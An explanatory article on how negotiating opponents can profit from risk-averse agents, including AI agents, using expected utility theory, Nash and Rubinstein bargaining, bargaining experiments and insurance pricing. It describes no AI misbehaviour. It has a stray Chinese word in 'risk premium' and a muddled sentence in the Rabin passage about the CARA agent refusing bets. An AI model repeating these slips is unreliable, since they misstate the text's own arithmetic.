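# Exploitability of Risk-Averse AI Agents in Negotiation and Strategic Interaction

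## Risk aversion and what it means to exploit it

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average payoff. Someone who would rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 is risk-averse, and most people are when the sums are large. Economists use the idea to explain why households buy insurance and why investors demand a higher average return from shares than from bank deposits. In bargaining, an opponent who knows that an agent dislikes risk can offer it certainty in exchange for worse terms, or threaten it with uncertainty that it will make concessions to avoid. Exploiting risk aversion means using this knowledge to get more from the agent than from a risk-neutral agent in the same position, which would care only about the average payoff.

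Game theorists also use "exploitability" as a technical term for how much an opponent gains by playing the best reply to an agent's actual strategy instead of an equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. A risk-neutral agent that plays badly is exploitable in this sense too.

### Pricing a gamble

The standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) writes this as a sum: for outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent chooses as if it maximised such a sum whenever its preferences meet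 four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: for any three ranked gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third thing leaves their ranking unchanged.

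In expected utility theory, a risk-averse agent has a utility function that flattens as payoffs rise, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson reports a long-running objection to this definition, which is that two people could value money in exactly the same way and still differ over a bet because one enjoys gambling and the other hates it. The dispute matters little to an opponent in a negotiation, who needs to predict which offers the agent will accept.

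A common utility function for risk-averse agents is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and a larger α means more risk aversion. It has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to be risk-averse, uses α = 0.01 in its running example, with wealth in dollars. Suppose such an agent owns a 50% chance of $100. The utility of $100 is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632, and the utility of nothing is 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.316. A sure $37.99 has the same utility, since 1 − e^(−0.01 × 37.99) ≈ 0.316.

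That sum is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. The风险 premium is the difference between the average payoff of $50 and the certainty equivalent, about $12. A risk-neutral buyer who pays $38 gains $12 on average, and the agent sells willingly because it values the gamble at one cent less than the price.

Extra wealth multiplies every e^(−αw) term by the same factor, which cancels when the agent compares two options. A CARA agent thus makes the same choices between gambles whether it is rich or poor, and the buyer can name the price without knowing the seller's bank balance. The size of the stakes, on the other hand, matters a great deal. For α = 0.01:

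| Prize, at a half-chance | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.499 | $0.001 |
| $10 | $5.00 | $4.88 | $0.12 |
| $100 | $50.00 | $37.99 | $12.01 |
| $1,000 | $500.00 | $69.31 | $430.69 |

The last certainty equivalent is close to the maximum possible. CARA utility never exceeds 1, so this agent would sell a 50% chance of any prize, however large, for $70.

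Under power utility, x^g with g between 0 and 1, an agent's valuation of a gamble instead depends on how much wealth it counts. A smaller g means more risk aversion, and g = 1 is risk-neutral. With g = 0.5, an agent that counts only its winnings values the 50% chance of $100 at $25. If it already has $1,000 and includes that money, it values the chance at $49.40, so a buyer paying that price would gain only $0.60 on average.

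Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, turned this observation into a general criticism. Any utility function over total wealth that gives sensible answers for very large stakes predicts almost no risk aversion at $10, $100 or even $1,000. Conversely, someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 is convenient for arithmetic but a poor model of a person, because it refuses an even chance of losing just $100 or gaining any sum at all.

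### A small share, a loss, and a money pump

The word "exploitation" covers outcomes of very different severity. The $38 sale is a mild case because the risk-averse seller still prefers it to no deal. The seller will take anything above $37.99 and the buyer will pay anything below $50, so they have a mutual gain of about $12 to divide. A price of $44 would split it evenly. At $38 the buyer gets nearly all of it, whereas a risk-neutral seller would have held out for $50.

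An agent can also end up worse off than if it had never dealt with the opponent. Suppose the opponent threatens to toss a coin and, on heads, destroy $100 of the agent's property. The average loss is $50, so a risk-neutral agent would pay at most $50 to stop the toss, while the CARA agent would pay up to $62. If the CARA agent believes the threat, it does better by paying, but this leaves it up to $62 poorer than if the opponent had stayed away. If the same danger came from a storm, a $61 insurance policy would again benefit both sides, with most of the gain going to the insurer.

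An agent can also lose through ignorance. If it sells its gamble for $38 because it does not know that the true chance of winning is 90%, it gives up something it would have valued at $84. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) points out that an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational.

A money pump is worse than either, because it needs no threat and no secret. In Gustafsson's example, a job candidate in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate prefers. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract again and has lost $60.

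A candidate who foresees the whole sequence can defeat this version by taking the first swap and stopping. But a dean can rearrange the offers. He first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship in place. If the candidate refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer, they would choose the assistant post over the full professorship, so the middle offer is really a choice between associate and assistant, and they would choose associate. The first choice is therefore between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. The candidate prefers the full professorship even at that price, so they pay $20 to keep a contract they already have.

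Nobody can money-pump a consistent expected-utility maximiser. Each option has one expected utility, so cyclic preferences would require an option's expected utility to be larger than itself. Risk aversion changes the expected utilities but doesn't make preferences cyclic. The CARA agent that sells its gamble for $38 will pay no more than $37.99 to buy it back.

This depends on the agent having consistent preferences, which some cautious agents lack. For example, someone might prefer a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people find both preferences natural, but together they violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first with each chance of winning multiplied by two-thirds.

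Suppose this person holds a ticket that survives a first draw with probability two-thirds and then pays $3 million if a coin lands heads. A dealer announces that, if the ticket survives, he will offer her a sure $1 million in place of the coin toss. She knows she would accept, which would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and today she prefers the ticket as it is. So she pays the dealer not to make the offer, even though she could keep the ticket for free by refusing the offer. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the sure $1 million to the coin toss also prefers a two-in-three chance of $1 million to the original ticket, and so has no reason to pay.

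*Risk-Averse AIs* claims the same immunity for CARA agents, but it adds that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, so a real AI system can only approximate it, and the errors may make the system exploitable.

Small losses add up even for a perfectly consistent agent. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add, so it will sell a hundred separate 50% chances of $100 for $3,800, or $38 each. Together the gambles pay $5,000 on average, and the buyer loses money only if fewer than 38 of them pay off, which has a probability below 1%. *Risk-Averse AIs* counts this consistency as a merit because the agent won't abandon its risk aversion in response to arguments about the long run, but it also means that the buyer's discount per gamble doesn't shrink as the number of gambles grows.

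### Other reasons for taking a low offer

An agent that sells a gamble worth $50 on average for $38 may be loss-averse rather than risk-averse, meaning that it is more sensitive to losses, measured from the status quo, than to gains of the same size. Rabin thinks this explains much of people's caution over modest sums. In his example, a loss-averse person may refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but gladly accept a hundred such bets pooled together, which yield $5,000 on average with a 1-in-2,300 chance of any loss. An expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet across a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the pool. An opponent can influence a loss-averse agent by describing the same settlement as a loss avoided or as a gain forgone, but the description makes no difference to an agent that cares only about final wealth.

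Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Stefánsson illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. Gustafsson shows that these preferences, unlike ordinary risk aversion, are open to a money pump. In a negotiation, an ambiguity-averse seller who is told that the chance of winning is exactly one half should drop its extra discount, while a risk-averse seller would still take $38.

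An agent may also be eager to agree because it values closing the deal or pleasing the other side, apart from the money. An offer that involves no risk can detect this. A risk-averse agent refuses to give up a guaranteed $50 for $38, however large its α. An agent that accepts has a weakness other than risk aversion, and an opponent can profit from it without any gamble or threat.

### When an opponent can profit

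An opponent first needs to know or infer the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose half of all sellers have α = 0.01 and will accept $38 for the gamble, while the other half have α = 0.005 and want about $44. A buyer who cannot tell them apart can offer $38 and gain $12 from half of them, or offer $44 and gain $6 from everyone, for an average of $6 per seller either way. If the buyer can tell them apart, offering each group the lowest price it will accept raises the average to $9.

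The opponent must also control some of the risk, by creating it, taking it over, or deciding whether it stays. The curvature of a utility function has no effect on a choice between sure things. In the $38 sale, the buyer has leverage because it can take over the seller's gamble. In many negotiations, the leverage comes from the power to walk away and cause a breakdown, in which talks end without a deal and each side gets its disagreement outcome.

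Finally, the agent must have no better partner available. If a second risk-neutral buyer appears, it can offer $39, the first can counter with $40, and the bidding stops near $50. The seller is as risk-averse as before but loses almost nothing because of it.

### Why AI agents raise the question

A developer can run one set of trained weights as many identical instances, so an opponent can probe a few of them and apply the result to all the rest. Working out a human negotiator's attitude to risk tells the opponent about only that person. Because findings about the AI agent can be reused across its copies, a $12 gain per sale becomes worth some research.

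Training also shapes an AI's attitude to risk, whether or not anyone intends it to. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) needed only 32 training examples to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose risk-aversely between gambles. If developers adopt the proposal and publish the degree of risk aversion they aim for, opponents will not have to infer it.

An AI agent usually bargains for a principal, the person or firm it acts for, whose attitude to risk may be different. Hedge funds have this problem with human traders, who are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth, so the funds design salaries and bonuses to bring trades closer to risk neutrality. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AIs on the same principle, so that a system cautious about its own resources could still handle its employer's money in a risk-neutral way. Without such an arrangement, the mild kind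 of exploitation is no longer mild. If a risk-neutral firm's agent sells a thousand 50% chances of $100 at $38 each, the firm loses $12,000 on average, even though the agent prefers each sale to no deal.

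## Why the more cautious bargainer gets less of a fixed sum

Two players have $100 to divide. If they agree, each takes its share, and if they don't, both get nothing. Any agreement would give each player a certain amount, but the talks may fail. A player who holds out for more risks losing a share it could have now, and a cautious player is less willing to take that risk.

### Nash's solution

In 1950 John Nash described a bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities that two players can reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they do not. He listed four properties that a reasonable outcome should have, without modelling offers and counter-offers. The players should not pass up an agreement that both would prefer. If their positions are identical, they should do equally well. Rescaling one player's utility function, by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one, should not change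 the outcome, because the rescaled function describes the same preferences. Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. Nash proved that the only rule with all four properties is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains in utility over disagreement.

Suppose a cautious player has power utility x^g, where x is its share of the sum, and its opponent is risk-neutral. Disagreement gives both a utility of zero, so the product is (1 − x) · x^g. Maximising this is the same as maximising its logarithm, ln(1 − x) + g ln x, whose slope is zero when g/x = 1/(1 − x). The cautious player's share is therefore

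x = g/(1 + g).

At g = 1, both players are risk-neutral and split the money evenly. At g = 1/2, the cautious player gets one third and the opponent takes $66.67 instead of $50, gaining $16.67 from facing a risk-averse player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) also works through this square-root case.

Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of the two players' utilities, and an even split of $100 doesn't do that here. Moving one dollar from the cautious player to its opponent raises the opponent's utility by 2% (from 50 to 51) but lowers the cautious player's by only 1% (from √50 to √49), so the product rises. Each further dollar raises the opponent's utility by a smaller percentage and lowers the cautious player's by a larger one, until the two percentages are equal when the opponent gets $66.67 and the cautious player gets $33.33.

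A player with utility exponent g facing one with exponent h gets g/(g + h) of the money, so the split depends only on the ratio of their exponents. Two players with square-root utility, for example, split the money evenly.

Nash's solution depends on risk attitude because it is invariant to the scale of each player's utility but not to its curvature. Replacing a player's utility √x with 10√x leaves the split unchanged, while replacing it with x raises that player's share from one third to one half. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly writes that scale invariance makes the solution ignore risk attitude, which the one-third example in the same work contradicts.

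How much a cautious player loses depends on its utility function, on the stakes and on how much wealth it counts. Against a risk-neutral opponent, Nash's solution gives:

| Cautious player | Sum to divide | It receives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility, g = 0.5 | $100 | $33.33 | 33% |
| Power utility, g = 0.1 | $100 | $9.09 | 9% |
| Power utility, g = 0.5, counting $1,000 of savings | $100 | $49.70 | 50% |
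| CARA, α = 0.01 | $10 | $4.94 | 49% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $100 | $44.29 | 44% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $1,000 | $217.73 | 22% |

Compared with an even split, the CARA agent that sold a coin toss for $38 loses 6 cents when bargaining over $10 and $282 when bargaining over $1,000. The agent with square-root utility that counts its savings as part of its wealth loses only 30 cents on the $1,000. This is consistent with Rabin's criticism that an agent with plausible risk aversion over its total wealth should be nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small relative to that wealth.

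### Who gives way

Nash's four properties determine an outcome but don't explain how the players reach it. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for the haggling itself. At each stage, a player can accept the other side's current offer or insist on its own demand and risk a breakdown. Each player has a highest probability of breakdown at which it would still insist, and the player with the lower probability concedes.

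Suppose each player demands $60 of the $100 and offers the other $40. The risk-neutral player insists as long as (1 − p) × 60 is more than 40, so it tolerates a breakdown risk p of up to 0.33. The square-root player needs (1 − p) × √60 to be more than √40, so it tolerates a risk of only up to 0.18 and therefore concedes.

The cautious player also has to keep conceding. If it cuts its demand to $50, the risk-neutral player's tolerance falls to 0.17, since it now has less to gain by insisting, but the cautious player's tolerance falls to 0.11. The cautious player has the lower tolerance at every demand above $40, so it ends up accepting the $40. The risk-neutral player could have done better by opening higher. If it had demanded $80, both players would have had to concede, and they would have settled on $66.67 for the risk-neutral player and $33.33 for the cautious one.

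That meeting point is Nash's solution, and a line of algebra explains why. The cautious player tolerates less risk than its opponent when

1 − u(offer)/u(demand) < 1 − v(offer)/v(demand),

where u is its own utility function, v is the opponent's, and each player's "offer" is what the other side proposes to give it. Rearranging this shows that the product of utilities is smaller under the cautious player's proposal than under its opponent's. Whoever has proposed the smaller product concedes, so the concessions climb towards the largest product available.

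Zeuthen's rule assumes that each side knows the other's tolerance for risk. This assumption fails when players can hide their tolerance. The rule also assumes, without explaining why, that the side less tolerant of risk will concede. Later models derive this behaviour from the players' interests.

### The general theorem

The figure of one third depends on the square-root function, but the direction of the effect does not. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that replacing a player with a more risk-averse one gives any opponent more under Nash's solution. Here, the replacement is more risk-averse if it dislikes every gamble that the original player dislikes, and dislikes it more. This means that if the original player has utility u, the replacement has utility φ(u), where φ is an increasing function that flattens as u rises.

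If no deal gives both players zero utility, then φ(0) = 0. At the original agreement, one more dollar would have raised the original player's utility by the proportion u′/u, which equaled the opponent's proportional loss. For the replacement, the proportional gain is φ′(u)u′/φ(u). This is smaller than u′/u because φ starts at zero and flattens, so φ(u) is larger than φ′(u) × u. Moving some money to the opponent therefore raises the product of utilities.

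Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, put the same condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a player's utility rises when its share rises by 1%. The player with the higher elasticity at the point of agreement is the tougher bargainer, and under Nash's solution the two players' shares are in the same ratio as their elasticities. Power utility has an elasticity of g everywhere, so a player with g = 1/2 gets half as much as a risk-neutral opponent, whose elasticity is 1.

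In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition about removing unchosen options with a different one. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of the most utility it could gain. For a square-root player against a risk-neutral one, this means √x = 1 − x, where x is the cautious player's share of the $100, so the cautious player gets $38.20. This recovers less than a third of what that player loses under Nash's solution, though Garrido-Merchán presents it as protection for the risk-averse side. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that greater risk aversion is a disadvantage under this solution too.

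### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model derives a division from the players' individual moves. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal one period later. They can continue like this forever. Each period of delay multiplies the utility of an agreement by a discount factor δ < 1. A responder will accept anything at least as good as waiting to make its own proposal, so the proposer has no reason to offer more.

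With two risk-neutral players, a proposer who keeps the share s must leave the other player δs, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán calculates that the proposer keeps 52.6% when δ = 0.9 and 50.25% when δ = 0.99. The advantage of going first disappears as the loss from delay approaches zero.

Now give one player square-root utility. Let y be the share its risk-neutral opponent offers it, and z the share it keeps when it makes the proposal. The cautious player must be indifferent between accepting y now and getting z one period later, so √y = δ√z, or y = δ²z. The opponent must be indifferent in the same way, so 1 − z = δ(1 − y). Solving the two equations gives

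y = δ²/(1 + δ + δ²) and z = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

At δ = 0.9 the cautious player gets $29.89 of the $100 if its opponent goes first and $36.90 if it goes first itself. At δ = 0.99 the figures are $33.00 and $33.67. As δ approaches 1, both amounts approach one third of the $100, the cautious player's share in Nash's solution.

The cautious player does badly in this version of the game even though nothing in it is random, because the flattening of its utility function works like impatience: it would accept $81 now instead of $100 next period, while its opponent would want $90. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) also discusses a version due to Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in which the players do not mind waiting, but every rejection brings a probability 1 − δ that the talks end with nothing for anyone. For players who maximise expected utility, the equations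 are identical, so a 10% chance of breakdown after each rejection lowers the cautious player's share exactly as much as a 10% discount for delay.

Roth (1985), in *A Note on Risk Aversion in a Perfect Equilibrium Model of Bargaining*, showed that a player's equilibrium share in Rubinstein's game rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This result does not depend on the square-root function either. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reported that all the standard models built on lists of properties make the same prediction as Rubinstein's. The exception he gives is bargaining over agreements that are themselves gambles and could turn out worse than no deal.

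However, risk aversion can also raise a player's payoff, even when the players bargain over sure sums of money. Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008) found this in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* by solving the alternating-offers game exactly for a family of utility functions that includes CARA and power utility. The result holds without hidden information or any departure from expected utility theory.

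A player can be risk-averse over some sums and still get more than a risk-neutral player would if it has a minimum need. Suppose a player finds anything up to $40 no better than no deal, and its utility above that is √(x − 40), so it is risk-averse over sums above $40. Against a risk-neutral opponent, the product (100 − x)√(x − 40) is largest at x = 60, so this player gets $60, whereas a risk-neutral player in its place would get $50. The general theorem does not cover this player because it is not more cautious about every gamble. It would give up a sure $40 for even a tiny chance of $41, which a risk-neutral player would refuse to do.

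The rules of the negotiation can also matter. *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* (Osborne, 1985) studies a game related to wars of attrition, contests in which each side waits for the other to give in. In that game, a player who becomes more risk-averse can leave its opponent worse off.

### Experiments with people

Roth and his colleagues first designed bargaining games in which risk aversion could have no effect. In a binary lottery game, two players divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If they fail to agree, neither wins anything. Each player either wins their prize or gets nothing, so their expected utility is proportional to their number of tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. Nash's solution therefore predicts that each player will get 50 tickets, even if one prize is much larger than the other.

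Roth and Keith Murnighan tested this in 1982 with one player competing for $20 and the other for $5. When the $5 player did not know the size of the other prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each, as predicted. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared around 80 tickets for that player and 20 for the other, so that each would win $4 on average. Economists call a division that stands out like this a focal point. In an earlier experiment that described the prizes in units of an artificial commodity instead of money, the same information did not have the same effect. Roth takes this to mean that focal points depend on a shared sense of which demands are credible.

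Insisting on the better division led to more disagreements. They were most common, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and was unaware that the $20 player did not. The $20 player could then sincerely doubt a truthful claim that the other player had the smaller prize. When players could not be sure what the other side knew, the extra disagreements cancelled out the better terms, and $5 players who knew both prizes won no more on average than those who did not.

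*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985 working paper; journal article 1988) reintroduced risk aversion into the bargaining game in three studies. Participants first made a series of risky choices, typically between $5 for certain and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. Their choices differed enough to separate more risk-averse people from less risk-averse ones, and the experimenters then had members of the two groups bargain with each other.

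The players again divided lottery tickets, but now there were three possible payoffs. If they agreed, a lottery decided whether each player won a large or a small prize, and if they did not, each received a disagreement prize. Each pair played two games. In the first, the disagreement prize was below the small prize, so any agreement was better than a breakdown and caution should have been a weakness. In the second, the disagreement prize was above the small prize, so players who agreed could end up worse off than if they had refused. A cautious player needs more tickets to accept that risk, and the models predict that the player will get them. The experiment tested whether the more risk-averse player did better in the second game than in the first.

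The predicted effect appeared, but it was small. Murnighan and colleagues described their results as modest support for the models and found that focal points mattered more at the stakes they used. Volij and Winter call the support "mild".

A calculation suggests why. When a square-root player and a risk-neutral one bargain over their chances of winning $16 rather than $4, Nash's solution gives the cautious player 47.5 tickets if the disagreement prize is $3 and 51.7 if it is $5, a difference of about four. By comparison, the focal point in the $20 and $5 experiment was 30 tickets away from the even split. The predicted difference between real participants should be even smaller than four tickets, because a square-root player that counts only its winnings is extremely cautious for such small sums.

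The experiments are therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size when the stakes are high. Roth allows that larger prizes might strengthen the effect, and the CARA figures above also suggest this. When only a few dollars are at stake, a bargainer seems likely to gain more from a persuasive claim about what is fair than from knowing the other side's attitude to risk.

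### The risks that count

Every gamble in Zeuthen's comparison is between an agreement and a breakdown, so a player's attitude to gambles between two good agreements plays no part in it. This limits the general theorem. Rausser and Simon show that one player will do worse than another under Nash's solution if it is more averse to gambles over outcomes between a breakdown and the share the other player would have got. Greater aversion to gambles over good outcomes does not imply a smaller share. For any player, they construct another who is more risk-averse about every gamble except those that could end in breakdown or a very poor deal, and who still gets more from every opponent.

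A variant of their example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a player gets 90% of its possible utility from the first $10 and the remaining 10%, evenly spread, from the other $90. Its utility is linear between $10 and $100, so it is risk-neutral about a coin toss between $20 and $90, whereas a square-root player would trade the same toss for less than its $55 average value. Against a risk-neutral opponent, though, the square-root player gets $33.33 and this player gets only $10, because it would lose a lot of utility without a deal and gain little from a better one.

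Rausser and Simon leave open whether economists have given the original theorem too much weight or whether aversion to breakdown differs from aversion to other risks. Zeuthen's rule supports the second view. An opponent who has only watched an agent choose between profitable investments could easily misjudge how it will bargain.

A decent fallback also protects a cautious player, because it removes the worst outcomes from the gamble. Suppose the square-root player gets $25 if the talks fail, while its opponent still gets nothing. Nash's solution gives it $58.92, compared with $62.50 for a risk-neutral player with the same fallback. Its caution therefore costs it $3.58, compared with $16.67 without the fallback.

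### When risk aversion is about probabilities

Volij and Winter argue that the standard result is hard to interpret because expected utility theory uses one curve to represent a player's attitudes to both money and risk. Nash's solution gives a cautious player less even though the agreement carries no risk, and the model does not include the chance of breakdown that is supposed to explain this.

They therefore tried Menahem Yaari's 1987 dual theory, a different account of risk aversion. In this theory, a player values sure money at face value but distorts probabilities. A risk-averse player might, for instance, treat a probability p of winning as if it were p². That player would value a 50% chance of $100 at 0.25 × $100 = $25, the same as the square-root player does.

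The two agents would sell the same coin toss for $25, but when each bargains over $100 with a risk-neutral opponent, the dual-theory player gets $50 and the other gets $33.33. A sure share x is worth x to the dual-theory player, so Nash's product is (1 − x) · x, which is largest when the players split the money evenly. Volij and Winter prove that any two risk-averse players of this kind get equal shares, however risk-averse each is. In Rubinstein's game, too, a change in the players' risk aversion has no effect when impatience is their only reason to avoid delay.

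In the dual theory, attitudes to risk do matter when both players like gambling. Two such players would rather hold a lottery for the whole sum than divide it, and a player who becomes keener on risk gets a lower chance of winning. This reverses the usual pattern, because the less risk-averse player does worse. Under expected utility theory, two risk-lovers would toss a fair coin for the money, however much each enjoys risk.

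An opponent gains nothing by merely making the cautious dual-theory player wait, but it can gain a great deal from a credible risk that a rejection will end the talks. If each rejection brings a 10% chance of breakdown, the player treats the 90% chance of continuing as 0.81, so it would accept $81 now instead of holding out for $100. This is the same condition, y = δ²z, that the square-root player faced in Rubinstein's game, and it leads to the same split. The cautious player gets $29.89 if the risk-neutral opponent goes first, and its share approaches one third as the risk per round shrinks towards zero.

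Volij and Winter think experiments should decide between the two theories, but the existing ones do not settle the question. Murnighan and colleagues used games that ended at a fixed deadline, so a player who rejected a late offer risked getting no deal. Both theories predict that the more cautious player will do worse under those conditions.

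## Insurance and other deals with uncertain payoffs

When two players divide a fixed sum, the only risk is that the talks fail, and under Nash's solution the more risk-averse player gets less. Many other deals have uncertain payoffs, or exist to remove a risk that one side already faces. In these deals, risk aversion can worsen an agent's terms, improve them or make no difference.

### One insurer or several

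Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 has a 50% chance of losing $100. Its average loss is $50, but it would pay up to $62.01 for full cover, which is the premium P that satisfies e^(0.01P) = ½ + ½e. A risk-neutral insurer that charges this premium makes an average profit of $12.01. Real insurers come close to risk neutrality when they hold many independent policies.

The agent is no worse off with insurance, because it is indifferent between paying $62.01 and running the risk. But a risk-neutral agent would have paid at most $50, so the insurer's whole profit comes from the agent's risk aversion.

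Competition from a second risk-neutral insurer would push the premium towards $50, leaving the $12 with the agent. If instead the agent bargains with a single insurer and they reach Nash's solution, the premium lies between these extremes:

| Client's α | Highest acceptable premium | Premium under Nash's solution | Premium with competing insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $56.19 | $53.10 | $50 |
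| 0.01 | $62.01 | $56.09 | $50 |
| 0.02 | $71.69 | $61.41 | $50 |

With competing insurers, the client's risk aversion doesn't affect the premium. With a single insurer, doubling the client's risk aversion (α) from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the bargained premium by more than $5. Most of this increase occurs because the gain to be divided grows from $12.01 to $21.69. The insurer's share of the gain rises only from 51% to 53%.

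Kihlstrom and Roth proved in 1982 that a risk-neutral insurer always does better against a more risk-averse client under Nash's solution. Li, Sun and colleagues extended the result to risk-averse insurers in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, for a family of utility functions that includes CARA. However, a risk-averse insurer has less to gain from the sale. If both sides have α = 0.01, their best deal is to split the loss equally, and their combined gain is $5.83 instead of $12.01.

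These calculations assume full cover from a risk-neutral insurer. Boonen and Chi study proportional insurance, which pays a fixed fraction of any loss, when both the client and the insurer are risk-averse. Under certain conditions on the two sides' wealth and preferences, a more risk-averse client buys more cover and pays a higher premium.

Anthropelos and Boonen (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, describe the premium as the seller's lowest acceptable price plus a fraction δ of the total gain, where δ measures the seller's bargaining power. In the $100 example, this would be $50 + δ × $12.01. In their model, both sides can choose how risk-averse to appear. In every equilibrium that benefits both sides, the two declare the same risk aversion, whatever their true attitudes. The total gain stays the same, but the premium can change a lot. If one side can commit to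 its declaration first, it takes the whole gain by copying the other's preferences. In the $100 example, a client who could convincingly appear risk-neutral would pay $50, while an insurer that could convincingly appear as cautious as its client would charge $62.

### When signing is the gamble

An insured agent gives up a risk by signing. Now suppose that the agent takes one on. A deal carries a half-chance of losing $50, and disagreement pays nothing. A risk-neutral agent will sign if the other half-chance pays at least $50. The CARA agent needs an upside x for which

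½(1 − e^(0.5)) + ½(1 − e^(−0.01x)) ≥ 0,

which means at least $104.62. If the possible loss were $70, no upside would be large enough.

A risk-averse agent can obtain a larger share in bargaining when the deal could lose it money. Suppose the CARA agent can start a venture with a risk-neutral partner. If the venture succeeds, the two divide $200, and if it fails, the agent loses $50. Both outcomes are equally likely. Under Nash's solution, a risk-neutral agent would receive $125 on success, and each side would gain $37.50 on average. The CARA agent receives $147.09 on success, which raises its average gain to $48.54 and lowers its partner's to $26.46.

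Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, explain why risk aversion is not always a disadvantage. If an agreement could leave a player worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse player must receive better terms to accept it. The agent gets those terms because its refusal is credible, since a deal with a smaller upside might be worse for it than no deal.

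Even with better terms, the CARA agent values its side of the venture at only $6.27, because it still bears the risk of losing $50. If success brought in only $100, the agent would refuse the venture even if it could keep all of that money, although the venture would earn $25 on average. A risk-neutral agent and its partner could have shared that $25.

The advantage also disappears if the partner can take over the loss, because it can then pay the agent a fixed fee and keep all the risk. Under Nash's solution, the fee would be $34.21 and the partner would keep $40.79 on average, more than the $37.50 it would get from a risk-neutral agent. The CARA agent also prefers the fee to a gamble it values at $6.27. A partner who wants to profit from an agent's caution should therefore offer the agent certainty where possible.

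Roth and Rothblum characterise when risk aversion is an advantage, a disadvantage or irrelevant under Nash's solution, provided that the disagreement outcome involves no uncertainty. Dividing lottery tickets, as in the bargaining experiments, shows all three cases. Suppose each of 100 tickets carries a 1% chance of a personal $100 prize, and a player who does not win gets nothing. The opponent also gets nothing if the talks fail, while the agent's disagreement outcome varies:

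| Agent's outcome if talks fail | Tickets if risk-neutral | Tickets if CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $20 | 40 | 32.5 |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Receives $20 | 60 | 64.3 |

In the first row, even a losing ticket is better than a breakdown, so the cautious agent gives up tickets to secure a deal. In the last row, agreeing puts a sure $20 at risk, so the agent needs more tickets to accept. The middle row is a binary lottery game, in which attitudes to risk have no effect.

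### When a breakdown is risky too

A failed negotiation may also have an uncertain result. For example, a firm that cannot agree on a settlement may go to court, and an uninsured client keeps its original risk. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes* (Zilcha, Zhou and Safra, 1990) extended the analysis to such cases. In these cases too, risk aversion does not always favour the opponent.

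Li and colleagues separate two effects of an agent's risk aversion. A more risk-averse agent is a weaker bargainer, which helps its opponent. Its risk aversion also changes the gain to be divided, measured as the certainty equivalents of agreement minus those of disagreement. If agreement is certain and only disagreement is risky, greater risk aversion lowers the value of disagreement to the agent and leaves the value of agreement unchanged. The gain therefore grows, and both effects help the opponent, as in the insurance example.

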